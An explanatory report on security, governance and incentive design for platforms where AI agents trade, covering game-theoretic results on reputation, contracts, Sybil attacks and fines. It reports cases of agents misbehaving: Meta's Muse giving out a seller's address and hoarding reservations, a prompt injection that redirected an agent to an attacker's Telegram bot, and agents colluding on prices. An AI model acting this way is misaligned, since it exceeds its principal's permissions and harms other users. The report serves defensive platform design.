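# Security, governance and incentive design in multi-agent AI platforms

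## What a platform for AI agents is and what its design can control

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop. The model chooses a step towards a goal, the software carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. Agents belonging to different people and organisations now interact in marketplaces, forums and exchanges. A platform is a shared environment of this kind, where agents find each other, communicate and act on each other. Its operator writes the rules and the platform software, but usually hasn't built the agents that use it.

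Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small example. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turned a channel of its office chat system into a classified-ads market. Sixty-nine employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the standing instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. Software cycled through the agents at random, and on its turn each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary English, with no set format for bids, and none asked its owner for approval (an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment). They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

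Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market in which no deals were carried out. In two of these, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. In a survey afterwards, participants saw the results of all four runs without knowing which model had acted for them. On a scale where 4 meant an even bargain, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. In an ordinary market, a seller would see only one result and would be even less likely to notice the $27 difference.

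### Who sees what, and who can change it

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent developer builds the agent. The deploying organisation, which may have bought the agent from someone else, configures it, gives it permissions and puts it to use. The operator runs the platform and sets its rules. In Project Deal, the employees were the principals, and Anthropic filled the other three roles as well as being their employer. This arrangement kept the experiment simple but is unusual for a platform. When different parties hold these roles, each sees and controls only part of the system.

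| Party | Information it has | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The text and data that reach its model: instructions, messages, search results | Only what its tools and the platform's actions allow |
| Principal | Its own wishes, and whatever the agent reports back | Instructions, permissions, and whether to use the agent at all |
| Agent developer | The agent's design, and its logs if the developer also hosts it | Training, tools, default limits, approval steps |
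| Deploying organisation | Its own agents' inputs, actions and logs | Its own agents' configuration, permissions and points of human review |
| Operator | Messages and transactions that pass through the platform | Who may join, which actions exist, what they cost, what the log keeps, what follows a breach |

A sale in Toronto in late September 2026 showed how little a principal may know about what their agent is doing. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's personal agent, deal with buyers. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, gave out Robb's home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived late at night. Robb knew nothing about it. He had a standing setting that allowed replies to Marketplace messages (EconoTimes, 2026,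 *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*), but he had expected Muse to ask again before anyone came to the door. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), written while Meta was still investigating, left open whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted within them.

An agent allowed to reply in free text can also disclose an address. If disclosing an address and arranging a visit had been separate actions, each with its own format, the software could have required Robb's approval for them without requiring it for haggling. Meta was well placed to do this because it builds the agent and runs the marketplace. In March 2026, it had also added an AI feature for answering buyers to the marketplace, which receives more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the United States and Canada (Meta, 2026). An operator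 dealing with someone else's agent could control only the platform's side. The buyer in Toronto was human, so the case doesn't test how agents deal with each other, but an agent in the buyer's place would not have kept Robb any better informed.

### How much governance the agents share

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

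Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, alter or stop any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework. This framework combines an agreement on obligations, disputes and liability with shared infrastructure: message formats, identity systems, reputation systems and monitoring. The participants may negotiate the framework among themselves, or a single mediating party may set its terms. In *open environments*, agents interact with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure. There is no central authority, and any common rules are voluntary standards.

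A shared platform mostly falls under federated governance. Reid and colleagues classify marketplaces as federated systems, in which participants' interests diverge and one party sets the rules. An operator can reject a message, suspend an account or hold back a payment, but it cannot see a seller's private floor price or retrain the seller's model. The organisation that deploys an agent has full control of that agent but none over the other party's.

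Some cases don't fit these categories neatly. Project Deal falls under singular governance because Anthropic configured and ran every agent, even though the 69 principals had opposed interests. A marketplace that lets anyone register without a check is close to the open tier, because the operator can't enforce its terms on people it can't find. Agents can also leave the environment they were placed in. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection (text in an agent's input that it wrongly obeys as an instruction) to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram, where the original environment's rules didn't apply.

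Reid and colleagues do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, so applying their scheme to a second-hand market extends it, though the test of what binds both sides carries over easily enough. They also treat an operator that introduces its own agents as just another participant. This is convenient, but the operator, unlike other participants, can rewrite the rules and read its rivals' messages.

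### Why sound agents do not make a sound platform

Testing an agent alone shows how it behaves on the test inputs, but on a platform its inputs are mostly other agents' outputs, which change as those agents adapt. Some harms also consist of many acts that are harmless individually but harmful as a pattern. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the government's plain-language summary of the study, therefore analyses the system as a whole. Four kinds of failure recur.

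*Miscoordination* can occur without bad intent. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order form with a deadline field. The buyer's agent takes the deadline to mean the day the goods arrive, while the supplier's agent takes it to mean the day they leave the warehouse. Both agents fill in and read the form correctly, but the goods arrive late. A common format does not prevent this unless the participants have also agreed on what its words mean.

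*Spreading compromise* passes from one agent to the next. It can begin with a mistake. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, one agent referred to a contact list that had never existed, and a second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The others took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted. They tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. An attacker can cause the same kind of spread deliberately by planting an instruction that tells each agent to act on it and pass it on. People have already posted instructions aimed at agents that come across them on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents.

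*Conflict of interest* appears when an agent serves its principal in a way that harms everyone else. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026), the news site The Verge tested Muse on The RealReal, a second-hand luxury shop where shoppers can reserve an item for 20 minutes. The agent kept renewing its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind items for hours, which prevented other customers from buying them, and bought nothing. The shop's rule seems to have relied on human shoppers getting tired of renewing by hand. A limit on renewals or a small charge for each would restrain agents in the same way.

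*Collusion* is coordination between agents that benefits them at the expense of others and breaks the platform's rules. Agents can collude without exchanging messages. For example, two sellers' agents, each told only to maximise profit, might watch each other's prices. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches it instead of undercutting, and both keep raising their prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms, though the algorithms had no explicit channel between them. The algorithms were not language models, so the study is evidence that this mechanism occurs in real markets, but not of how prone today's agents are to it.

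### Controls, rules and payoffs

An operator has three kinds of measures against such failures. A *security control* is a technical measure that limits or detects the actions of an agent or attacker, such as a permission check, a message filter or a monitor. A *governance structure* determines who makes, applies, checks and changes the rules. An *incentive mechanism* is a rule that changes the payoffs of actions, such as a deposit, a contract or a reputation score.

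Across the families, a platform can use *prevention*, which refuses a forbidden action before it takes effect, or *deterrence*, which allows the action and penalises it afterwards. In one of the study's invented cases, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, notices partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A platform that looked up the current limit at the moment of commitment would refuse the sale. To make this possible, the company has to share the limit, and the purchase has to be a *typed action*, which has a fixed format with fields for buyer, item and price, so that software can compare it with a rule without interpreting free text.

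Deterrence works only if someone can detect the breach and trace it to a party that the penalty can hurt, and if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain. If a breach earns $100 and the operator catches one in five, the fine must exceed $500 to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. Prevention does not depend on this calculation, but the rule's author must have foreseen the act and the software must be able to recognise it. A platform can refuse a price above a ceiling, but it cannot refuse a price raised in the hope that a rival will follow, because the listing looks the same as an honest one.

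Reid and colleagues use "prevention control" broadly, for anything that lowers the chance of a failure, including reputation systems. Under a narrower usage, a bad score after a broken promise counts as deterrence. What they call recovery, such as a cooling-off period in which a principal can cancel, is neither prevention nor deterrence, because it undoes some of the damage and need not punish anyone.

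The families depend on each other. In the example of the reserved handbags, if the shop allows two renewals per account, the agent's principal can get around the limit by opening a second account unless an identity check prevents it. A party that can act through many identities that appear independent, which is a *Sybil attack*, can also have them praise each other to inflate a reputation score. Reid and colleagues point out that even without such inflation, a score means little if an agent with a bad one can return under a new name. The incentive mechanism therefore depends on a security control, the identity check. That check in turn depends on governance, because it needs a party with the standing to issue and revoke identities and a procedure for people it has wrongly locked out. If the participants are to check the operator as well, they need a *shared record*, a log of signed actions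 that several parties can inspect and none can alter unnoticed.

Security also depends on incentives. An agent's reasoning log is the obvious place to look for collusion, but the organisation that deployed the agent is best placed to check it and profits if the collusion succeeds. Reid and colleagues therefore want the platform's agreement to impose such monitoring on every participant. Similarly, they note that a company whose agents voluntarily limit their use of shared resources loses out to companies whose agents do not.

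### An older idea and what language models changed

The idea of regulating the place where agents meet, and not their inner workings, long predates language models. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues trace its history in *Institutional AI* (2026). In 1995 the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz wrote about *social laws*, which are constraints that a designer imposes on all agents to rule out bad equilibria and coordination failures, while leaving each agent free to choose within them. An everyday equivalent is the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road.

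From 2001 Marc Esteva and others developed *electronic institutions*. The designer of an institution specified its roles, its scenes (such as an auction), the messages each role could send in each scene, and the steps from one scene to another. Owners could give their agents any bidding strategy, but if the institution's rules made bids valid only once a lot was open, an early bid would have no effect. By 2004 a system named AMELI was running such specifications as live services. Researchers in this field called prevention *regimentation*, deterrence *enforcement*, and the revision of rules after a failure *meta-governance*. They also found, as is still true, that a monitor in an open system sees only part of what happens, and that detecting a violation can be harder than deciding on the penalty.

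Language-model agents upset several assumptions behind these designs. The most important is that agents can send only messages from a fixed list, as they did in an electronic institution. Schroeder de Witt (2025) observes in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that today's agents often communicate in free-form text instead of through rigidly defined interfaces. He regards this freedom as essential to their general usefulness and as the source of new threats. An agent that reads English can trade on a site nobody adapted for it, but a home address, a false claim or a hidden command can reach it through the same channel as a price.

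Agents from different companies may also run on the same few models. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. An operator who counts five agreeing agents as five independent opinions will therefore be overconfident. A fault can also spread through a chain of agents before a human reviewer has opened the first alert, so human review only works for the few actions that the platform deliberately delays. Agents are also easy to copy, and one specification can produce a thousand running agents with the same flaw. Dismissal does not restrain an agent as it does an employee, because the agent's owner can start another. A penalty therefore has to reach the principal, or at least an identity that is hard to replace.

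Sources disagree about how new these problems are. Schroeder de Witt argues that interacting agents bring vulnerabilities fundamentally different from those of traditional systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argues that none of the failures is entirely new, and that the difference lies in speed, scale and the shrinking room for human oversight. The department has the better case on the failures themselves, since human traders also misread orders, spread rumours, hoard stock and fix prices. Its case is weaker on remedies, many of which relied on people being slow, few and easy to tell apart.

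### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical proofs and protocol designs support the firmest claims, but those claims depend on assumptions. A proof in game theory can establish that no player gains by breaking a rule, provided that players respond to payoffs as assumed. Experiments are needed to show whether language-model agents do. A protocol can guarantee that a signed log entry came from the holder of a particular key, but the signature does not show that the recorded event took place.

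Experiments put actual models into a constructed setting. Attack tests show that a given attack succeeds and how much a defence reduces its success, but a defence that passes them may still fail against an attack nobody tried. Trial markets and experiments on incentives or enforcement can identify causes by varying one rule at a time. Project Deal could identify causes because it assigned models at random, but its participants were volunteers from one company, and nobody was trying to cheat them. Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between such simplified tests and deployment. A system's possible states multiply as agents are added, identical starting points lead to different outcomes, and each test needs many costly repetitions.

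Running platforms have real owners, real money and uninvited attackers, which laboratories lack, but they seldom show how often something happens. Companies have reason to keep failures quiet, so the known cases tend to be dramatic ones. The Toronto sale, for example, became public because Robb posted his screenshots. Surveys record what organisations say they do, and official rules record what they must do, but both are weak evidence of whether those measures work. Repairs made after launch, such as an added identity check or spending limit, are better evidence of what the designers left out, though showing that a repair solved the problem requires comparing conditions before and after it.

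## What game theory proves about incentives on a platform

Game theory analyses situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A proof starts from a list of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff in every outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. On a platform, the agents choose the actions, but the payoffs are those of their principals.

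### A single encounter

Suppose two agents agree to swap goods by post. Each can cooperate by having the promised item sent, or defect by having a worthless one sent. One agent's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to compare ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, so both do better if both cooperate. But an agent always gets 1 more by defecting. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, so both agents defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's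 only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Letting the agents talk first does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs.

An operator cannot change how much a principal wants the goods, but it can change what surrounds the encounter.

### Repetition and reputation

Suppose the same two agents deal with each other repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that another follows. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 per round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

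2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

An agent that defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it has reason to cooperate only if it expects at least one later round on average. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7, but at δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4.

For cooperation to last, the agents must not know which round is the last. If both know that the tenth round is final, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they also defect in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

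Most pairs of agents on a marketplace meet only once. Suppose the platform pairs 100 agents at random each round, and each remembers only its own dealings. An agent that cheats a partner loses 1 only when they meet again, which happens on average in one round out of 99. Honesty is then the better choice only if the agent expects at least 99 later rounds, which requires δ to be at least 0.99. Reputation brings the threshold back down to 1/2 by letting every agent see how a partner has treated everyone else. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) sets out a version in which an agent starts in good standing and keeps it by cooperating with agents in good standing and defecting against those in bad standing. An agent that cheats then loses 1 in every later round, whoever its partner is.

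To apply this rule, agents need a record that shows whom each defection was against and how that party had behaved before. A count of defections alone doesn't distinguish a cheat from an honest agent that punished one, because both have defected. If the record shows only a count, agents may also avoid punishing cheats to keep their own records clean. Tewolde and colleagues prove their strongest result for reputation only when the record also includes the history of past partners.

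Even a perfect record of past behavior gives no incentive to behave well to an agent that will not return to the platform. A household that uses an agent once, to clear out an attic, loses nothing when the agent's score falls.

### Contracts and mediators

Contracts and mediators can produce cooperation in a single encounter. A *contract* here is a payment between the agents that depends on their actions. Suppose both agents accept a contract under which a lone defector pays an amount *t* to the cooperator. The defector's payoff falls to 3 − *t* and the cooperator's rises from 0 to *t*. Cooperating is now better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − *t*, and against a defector if *t* > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *t* exceeds 1, so cooperation becomes the dominant action. With *t* = 1.5, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, while an agent facing a defector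 gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both agents respond to these payoffs, neither defects, so neither has to pay.

Both sides have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player commits to unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Accepting carries no risk here, because if the other side refuses, both agents just play the original game. But the contract needs an enforcer who can determine what each party sent and collect the money.

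A *mediator* is a third party to which players may hand their decision, under a plan known in advance. Suppose the plan is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent then has three choices, with these payoffs:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
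| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating beats direct cooperation in every column. It beats direct defection when the other agent delegates and ties with it otherwise. Delegation is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better.

Escrow has much the same structure as a mediator. The service takes the goods from one side and the money from the other, completes the exchange if both have arrived, and otherwise returns what it holds. Nobody has to punish anyone, because the software performs the exchange itself. A mediator can therefore cover only actions that software can carry out, such as releasing a payment or transferring a licence, and not physical tasks such as packing a keyboard carefully.

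### One theorem for all four, and its gap

Tewolde and colleagues combine these results in one theorem. In any game with a finite number of players and actions, if every player prefers some other outcome to a given Nash equilibrium, the players can use a contract or a mediator to obtain the better payoffs in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. In this stricter kind of equilibrium, each player would also do best to carry out its threats if the occasion arose. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with full histories, provided that another round is likely enough.

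The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out bad ones. If every other agent always defects and rejects every contract, an agent gains nothing by cooperating or accepting alone, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In the mediator table, for example, delegating and defecting both give an agent a payoff of 1 when the other agent defects directly. An operator could make delegation the default, which would leave an agent no worse off and move the starting point towards the better equilibrium, but this remedy is not part of the proof.

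The mathematics applies equally to cooperation that harms outsiders. If "cooperate" means keeping a price high and "defect" means undercutting a rival, two sellers face the same payoff table, and grim trigger sustains their high prices whenever δ is at least 1/2. Buyers, who are not players in this game, pay those prices. A public history that lets honest traders avoid cheats also lets colluding sellers see who has undercut the others.

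### When a penalty deters

A fine changes payoffs as a contract does, but the calculation must allow for breaches that go undetected. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the probability that the operator detects the breach, and *F* the penalty. A breach is worth *g* − *pF* on average. It is unprofitable only if

*p* × *F* > *g*.

If an agent can gain $30 by sending a worthless item and the operator detects half of such cases, the fine must exceed $60 to make cheating unprofitable on average. This assumes the agent keeps the $30 even when caught. If the operator also reverses the sales it catches, the agent keeps the $30 only half the time, for an average of $15, so a fine above $30 is enough.

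Mistaken penalties raise the required fine further. If the operator also fines an honest agent with probability *q*, that agent pays *qF* per deal on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*. With a detection probability of one half and one honest deal in ten wrongly fined, the fine in the original example must exceed $75. An honest agent would then lose more than $7.50 per deal on average, which may be more than it earns. Better detection allows smaller fines, which reduce the amount an honest agent loses to each mistaken penalty.

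All of this assumes that the operator can collect the fine. Suppose an agent's principal can abandon the account and register another for $5. A rational principal would then replace the account rather than pay a $60 fine, so the largest penalty the operator can impose is $5. The principal still gains $30 from the breach, while the expected penalty is $2.50. Raising the fine to $6,000 changes nothing, and even certain detection would cost the principal only $5. If *k* is the cost of abandoning the account, the condition for deterrence is *p* × min(*F*, *k*) > *g*.

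The operator can raise *k* by requiring a deposit before the agent trades. If the agent forfeits a $65 deposit when caught, its expected loss from a breach is at least $32.50, which exceeds the gain. A good reputation can also deter breaches if it brings in enough business, since an agent that abandons its account loses the account's future earnings. But a newcomer has no such reputation to lose, and the operator can't distinguish it from a cheat that has returned under a new name.

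### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses because of this resemblance. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in randomly matched pairs. The payoffs are the ones used here minus 1, so each player earns 1 per round if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and an equal number of newcomers join. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

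If players cannot change names, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players who followed the rules last round, and defects against anyone who broke them. A player who cheats and then accepts the punishment gains 1 now but, if still present next round, gets −1 instead of 1. If α is the probability that a player leaves before the next round, the expected loss is 2 × (1 − α), which is at least as large as the gain when α is at most 1/2.

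If changing names is free, a player who cheats can return as a newcomer, and everyone will cooperate with them again. Collective punishment, in which all players defect forever after anyone defects, could in principle prevent this. But in a large population, a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation permanently.

A convention of *paying dues* survives such mistakes. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects, just often enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online trading in Magic cards, where the party without a reputation had to send its card first and hope for the other in return. Dues are inefficient because the newcomer loses 2 while the established player gains only 1. Average welfare falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). If 10 per cent of players leave each round,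 the community loses about 5 per cent of the value of full cooperation; at 20 per cent turnover, the loss is about 11 per cent. By the main theorem, no equilibrium does noticeably better when turnover is below 30 per cent, the population is large and mistakes are rare.

Turnover on an agent platform depends on whether names identify agents or their principals. If each agent has its own name and its principal creates it for a single task, almost every agent is a newcomer. If agents act under their principal's name, a thousand short-lived agents can build up one reputation, which the principal can lose.

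Entry fees turn the dues into an explicit charge. They cause no direct waste, since the money only changes hands, but a single fee works badly when users differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor, and the average stay lasts ten rounds. A cheat gains one unit of payoff from each defection, so a fee must cost the rich at least one unit to deter them. The same fee costs the poor 100 units, so they do not join, because a whole stay with full cooperation is worth only 10. A forfeitable deposit can be returned to honest users, but an authority must decide who has misbehaved, and users still have to find the money at the start.

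Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying, but need not learn which name the applicant will use. They compare the procedure to sealing the chosen name in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the applicant's signature on the outside and signs the envelope, and the carbon copies its signature onto the letter inside. Players can then distrust anyone without an identifier, and cooperation returns to the level it reaches with fixed names. The scheme weakens if people can borrow or buy other people's real identities to get extra identifiers.

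### Many identities at once

A Sybil attacker uses many identities at once, unlike a cheat who switches from one name to the next. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that a computer system can do little about this without an authority to vouch for identities. A participant could test newcomers itself, for example by giving each a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computation, but an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and create as many identities as it likes.

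Letting accepted participants vouch for others also gives attackers a way in. If admission requires *q* vouchers, any *q* colluding attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fake identities. Even one weak attacker can succeed if the honest participants do not coordinate the timing of their tests. For example, with 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten and get all 100 admitted. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

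This result is less discouraging for a platform than for an open environment, because a platform's operator can serve as the authority or rely on one, such as a bank or a company register. An open environment has no such party. Douceur also warns about systems that rely on an authority without acknowledging it. One storage system he discusses identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have removed this protection without any change to the storage system.

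*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation score can prevent an attacker from improving its rank with fake accounts. The paper treats ratings as a network, with a link from each rater to the party rated. A score is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on which account is which. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search ranking, is symmetric.

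For example, suppose a marketplace has 50 sellers, and one near the bottom registers 50 fake accounts and has them rate each other in exactly the pattern in which the real sellers have rated each other. The fake copy of the top seller now has the same position among the fake accounts as the top seller has among the real ones, so a score that depends only on the pattern of ratings must rate them equally. Loiseau notes that the impossibility remains even if the attacker may add only one extra identity.

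The solution is to treat some accounts differently from the start. In a *max-flow* score, each rating is like a pipe whose width reflects the amount of trust, and an account's score is the most that can flow to it from an account the operator trusts. Fake accounts connected only through the attacker cannot receive more than the attacker does, so none of them scores higher than the attacker could alone. PathRank, which scores accounts by their distance from the trusted account, also prevents the attacker from overtaking anyone. Someone has to choose the trusted account, so part of the security problem becomes a governance problem.

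Max-flow scores also guard against only a limited kind of gain from fake identities. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out that many fakes with modest scores can together be worth a great deal. If an attacker has earned a max-flow score of 100, each of 20 fakes behind it can also score 100, because the formula counts the same capacity again for each one. If every score entitles its holder to some credit, the attacker can borrow 20 times over. They propose the more modest goal of keeping the attacker's total benefit within a fixed multiple of the honest work it has contributed, however many identities it creates.

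Voting rules are also vulnerable to false names. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. To favour broad support over wealth, the rule adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. In the paper's example, five supporters who give 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 produces only 36. But if the objector could split the 36 among nine false names, each giving 4, the result would be (9 × 2)² = 324, which outweighs the supporters. The rule therefore depends on verifying that contributors are distinct humans, which the paper assumes a separate system will do.

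### A limit on every trading rule

Even if every agent has one identity and every deal is enforceable, a platform cannot guarantee that two agents will trade whenever trade would benefit both principals. This is because each side has private information about what the goods are worth to it.

In a simple example, a seller's lowest acceptable price is either $0 or $40, and a buyer's highest is either $10 or $50. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own limit. Trade is worthwhile except when a $40 seller faces a $10 buyer. The gain is $50 when a $0 seller faces a $50 buyer and $10 in each of the other two cases, so the average over all four is $17.50.

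A rule that completes every worthwhile trade must give both sides a reason to be truthful. A buyer with a limit of $50 could claim a limit of $10 and still trade with the $0 seller, half the time, at an average price of no more than $10, because a genuine $10 buyer would refuse to take part on worse terms. The lie is therefore worth at least $20 on average, and the rule must leave a truthful $50 buyer with at least that much. By the same reasoning, a $0 seller could claim to need $40 and make at least $20 on average, so the rule must leave a truthful $0 seller with at least $20 too. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the rule has to give each side an average of at least $10 per encounter, or $20 altogether, which is more than the $17.50 that trade creates on average.

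Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good and can refuse to take part, no trading rule can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The result assumes that the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. It covers free haggling as well as formal procedures, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a designer could build an equivalent rule under which both sides report their values truthfully to a coordinator.

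They also calculated the loss for a standard case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Completing every worthwhile trade would require an average subsidy of about $16.67 per encounter. Without a subsidy, the best possible rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. This rule achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains but misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, mostly those with little to gain. The two sides can reach this limit by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Under this procedure, a seller with a value of $40 does best to ask for $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 does best to offer $48.33, so they miss a trade that would have created $20 of value.

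The theorem doesn't cover every case, and some of the exceptions suit a platform. It assumes that every value in the range is possible. If the seller's limit can only be $10 or $40 and the buyer's only $0 or $30, a fixed price of $20 completes every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that two traders can sometimes trade with full efficiency if the usual assumption about how people value money is relaxed. It also reviews earlier proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A platform can therefore do better by bringing together many offers for similar goods than by leaving agents to haggle in pairs, though this helps little with a one-of-a-kind item.

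Private information would remain a problem even if an operator ran both agents, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, and could read both limits. If the operator used those limits to set the price, principals who knew this would have reason to give their own agents false ones.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI agents

All of these results depend on players responding to payoffs. When Tewolde and colleagues told recent models to maximise their own points, the models defected in almost every encounter, as the theory predicts, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Those prompts stated the payoffs as numbers, but a principal who asks an agent to sell a bicycle doesn't provide them. A prompt injection can also make the agent act against its principal's interests.

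Incentives may still work through the principal, who can reconfigure or replace an agent that keeps losing deposits. This is slower, and it requires the principal to notice the losses. In Project Deal, participants rated a weaker model's worse deals as no less fair, which suggests that many principals would not notice.

In the design by Chandra and colleagues, the AI agent owns nothing, and the organisation that deploys it posts a bond against misbehaviour. The bond gives the organisation a reason to configure the agent carefully and to stop it when it misbehaves. But if the fault lies in the underlying model, its developer loses nothing unless a contract or the law passes the cost back. A $65 deposit also does not deter a company that stands to gain $1 million from a breach, and a deposit large enough to deter it would exclude most private sellers.

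The mechanisms also differ in who has to observe the act, and in how far a new identity undermines them.

| Mechanism | Who must observe the act | Effect of a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The partner | The cheat can start again with the same partner or another |
| Reputation | Every later partner, through the record | The bad record disappears |
| Contract | Whoever enforces the payment | The cheat avoids any payment not held in advance |
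| Mediator | The mediator, which performs the act itself | None within a single deal |
| Fine | The operator | The loss shrinks to the cost of registering again, unless the operator holds a deposit |

Much of what matters in a sale happens outside the platform. An operator can see that a buyer has paid, but only the buyer sees what was in the parcel. Reputation systems therefore rely on users' reports, which are shaped by the users' own incentives. Friedman and Resnick's model assumes an accurate history, but they note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because users feared getting it in return. They advise operators to enforce explicit rules centrally wherever they can and to rely on reputation for the rest.

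Tacit collusion is harder still to deter, because a colluding seller's prices can look just like an honest one's. A detector that uses only prices may then flag both kinds of seller equally often. If it does, *p* equals *q* in the deterrence condition, so the left-hand side is zero and no fine is large enough to deter collusion.

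## Identity, delegation and records: what protocol designs guarantee

Fines, deposits and reputation scores only work if someone can establish who made an offer, what authority they had and what they did. Several open protocols are now designed to establish these facts for AI agents. A protocol is a set of rules for messages between different parties' programs. It can give firm guarantees, but only about the events its rules cover, and only if everyone's programs follow those rules.

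Most of the guarantees in these protocols come from two cryptographic tools. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given text, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a text. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

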